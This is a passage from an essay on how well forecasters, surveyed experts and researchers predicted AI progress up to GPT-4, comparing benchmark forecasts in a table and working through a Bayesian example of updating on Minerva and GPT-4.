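This is good evidence that GPT-4 was no leap on those four tests. It is weaker evidence of what people should have foreseen, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute GPT-4 had used until after its release, and the four tests were already too easy to show much. But broader data point the same way. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), from Epoch AI, examined 36 model sizes from 11 families, across a 100,000-fold range of compute. Overall scores on MMLU and BIG-bench followed a fairly smooth S-curve.

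Stephen McAleese published a forecast of GPT-4 on LessWrong in February 2023, a month before the model's release. He guessed GPT-4's training compute, used scaling laws to estimate its loss from that compute, and predicted its MMLU score from a straight line fitted to earlier models' losses and scores. His forecast was 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

McAleese described this as an error of 8.1%, which is the seven-point gap divided by GPT-4's actual score of 86.4%. A commenter replied that the share of wrong answers was a better measure near the top of the scale. McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about one and a half times the actual 13.6%. The best score before GPT-4 was 75.2%, so he had predicted a gain of about four points, and the actual gain was 11. That seems to me too large a miss to call the forecast accurate, though he correctly predicted an improvement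 and missed by half as much as Hypermind.

This was partly because he guessed about a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI later estimated. The straight line may also have contributed, because MMLU scores stay near chance until the loss is low enough and then climb. He also wrongly expected a model that handled only text. He later noted that most of his data came from 2020 and 2021, so he could have made nearly the same forecast two years earlier.

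The main forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Actual | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH by June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +38 |
| Hypermind, MMLU by June 2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10 |
| Hypermind, MATH by June 2023 | Summer 2022 | 64.1% | 69.6% | +6 |
| Hypermind, MMLU by June 2023 | Summer 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% | +14 |
| Steinhardt, MATH by June 2023 | July 2022 | 73% | 69.6% | −3 |
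| Steinhardt, MMLU by June 2023 | July 2022 | 82% | 86.4% | +4 |
| McAleese, GPT-4 on MMLU | February 2023 | 79.4% | 86.4% | +7 |

Shortly before GPT-4's release, the blogger nostalgebraist declined to give any numbers in *gpt-4 prediction*, whose full title adds that GPT-4 "won't be very useful". He argued that nobody could make such forecasts in a way that was "more than trivially informed". Steinhardt's forecast shows that this was too pessimistic for MMLU. Nostalgebraist had a better case about usefulness, which none of these forecasters had tried to measure.

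### Surveys of experts

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 and again in mid-2022 about tasks instead of test scores, such as when an AI would be able to write a high-school history essay.

The 352 experts surveyed in 2016 made good forecasts, though they expected game-playing and robotics to improve faster than they did, and language and programming to improve more slowly. For instance, they thought a system would be able to write simple sorting programs in Python around 2026, but this happened in 2021. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* points out that they expected AI-written history essays around 2023, and that only one of their 90% ranges was seriously wrong, the one for the video game Angry Birds.

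The experts of 2022 made worse forecasts despite knowing much more. They expected AI to be years away from writing the history essay and from answering factual questions better than an expert using a search engine. Planned Obsolescence counts both as achieved within months, by ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Whether a model met the essay milestone is a matter of judgement, however. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, someone who marked an essay by GPT-3.5 gave it "a 5 - maybe a 6", short of the high mark that the milestone required. The post's author thought that GPT-4 met the standard but had not checked closely. GPT-4 got one of the top two grades on the AP exams in both US and world history, which include essays, so it plausibly met the standard, though it is doubtful that GPT-3.5 did. If so, GPT-4 was probably the first model to reach the milestone, and the experts'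 forecast was wrong by years.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at predicting events) made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. Steinhardt judged that the AI specialists forecast progress on MATH and MMLU reasonably well, while the superforecasters again underestimated it. Both groups forecast that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million, though the specialists had started much higher and lowered their estimates after the discussion.

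By the second half of 2022, researchers could predict test scores fairly well and still be badly wrong about how people would soon use the models, because a score such as 82% on MMLU doesn't measure whether a teacher would accept an essay written by the model.

### When people changed their minds

A Planned Obsolescence post collected statements from researchers surprised by AI progress. Bengio told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others had not expected "the giant leap realized by systems like ChatGPT". Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and now described feeling a kind of terror. The post's author, who made grants to AI researchers, had also spoken privately to many who were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning, even after using ChatGPT.

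Only the last group was clearly talking about GPT-4. Bengio named ChatGPT, which came out three and a half months before GPT-4, and Hofstadter described a series of changes, from translation to poetry. The private conversations are hard to assess because nobody recorded what those researchers had expected. Machine-learning researchers seldom publish forecasts, so most of the evidence about their surprise comes from their later recollections.

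Others had changed their minds much earlier, some because of GPT-3. One LessWrong commenter had ignored the type of network behind GPT-3 until 2020, then changed course because the model could learn from examples in the prompt and write simple programs, two abilities many people had thought were far off. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, had argued since 2020 that models would keep improving as they got larger. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he wrote that many researchers first dismissed GPT-3 as a waste of money for modest gains, then claimed half a year later to have predicted it.

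Others were struck by Minerva. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 results wrote that no other LessWrong post that year had made them feel more doomed about AI, because skilled forecasters had given something a tiny chance and then it "just... happens". An engineer who built language models predicted the same year that people would come to see Minerva as the most important advance of 2022, and that a model would solve 80% to 90% of the MATH benchmark within two years. Steinhardt also gave a conference talk that year titled *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*

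Several people who had already changed their minds found GPT-4 unremarkable. The day after its release, Gwern commented that it looked like the obvious successor to GPT-3 that one might have predicted in May 2020, rather than three years of work by some of the best researchers in the field. Another commenter in the same discussion had expected it in 2021 and argued that progress had slowed, since OpenAI took one year to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and almost three to make a similar advance. Matthew Barnett, who had bet against very rapid progress, conceded early that spring but said he had changed his view some months before, partly because of ChatGPT.

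### Why an expected result should change little

Suppose that in early 2022 Anna and Ben each think there is a 30% chance that AI is advancing fast enough to be dangerous within a couple of decades. They also agree on how likely certain events are if this is true and if it is false. The 30% figure is invented.

| Event | If AI is advancing fast | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A result like Minerva's by mid-2022 | 50% | 10% |
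| A model like GPT-4 by spring 2023, after such a result | 90% | 70% |
| A model like GPT-4 by spring 2023, without such a result | 30% | 10% |

Anna reads the Minerva paper in July 2022. Such a result is five times as likely if AI is advancing fast, so her belief should rise a lot:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 68%

She now thinks a model like GPT-4 is 84% likely by spring. The probability is 90% on one view and 70% on the other, so when the model arrives, her confidence in the first view rises only from 68% to 73%.

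Ben doesn't follow the field and first hears about these models in March 2023, when GPT-4 is released. Averaging over whether something like Minerva had come first, he gives a model like GPT-4 a 60% chance of appearing if AI was advancing fast and a 16% chance if it wasn't. His belief that AI is advancing fast therefore rises from 30% to 62%. If he then learns about Minerva, it rises to 73%, the same as Anna's.

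Neither made a mistake. They ended up with the same evidence, but Ben got most of it on one day. Anna's belief moved only a little in March because she had already raised it, expecting that such a model would probably appear. She was still paying attention to evidence, and if no such model had appeared by spring 2023, her belief should have dropped from 68% to 42%.

Someone who had read the 2022 papers and was still at 30% in March 2023 may have been right to jump then, but the jump corrected for having missed what Minerva's results implied, the kind of error Carlsmith admitted to. It is little evidence of what GPT-4 itself had shown. Readers who had doubted Google's claims because nobody outside the company could check them had a better excuse.

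Forecasters were trying to predict how companies would behave as well as how capable their models would be. Gwern got the general direction right in 2022, but he also predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT's popularity panicked them into releasing theirs. Someone who already expected a model about as good as GPT-4 could reasonably have become more worried in the winter of 2022–23 because of how the companies were behaving.
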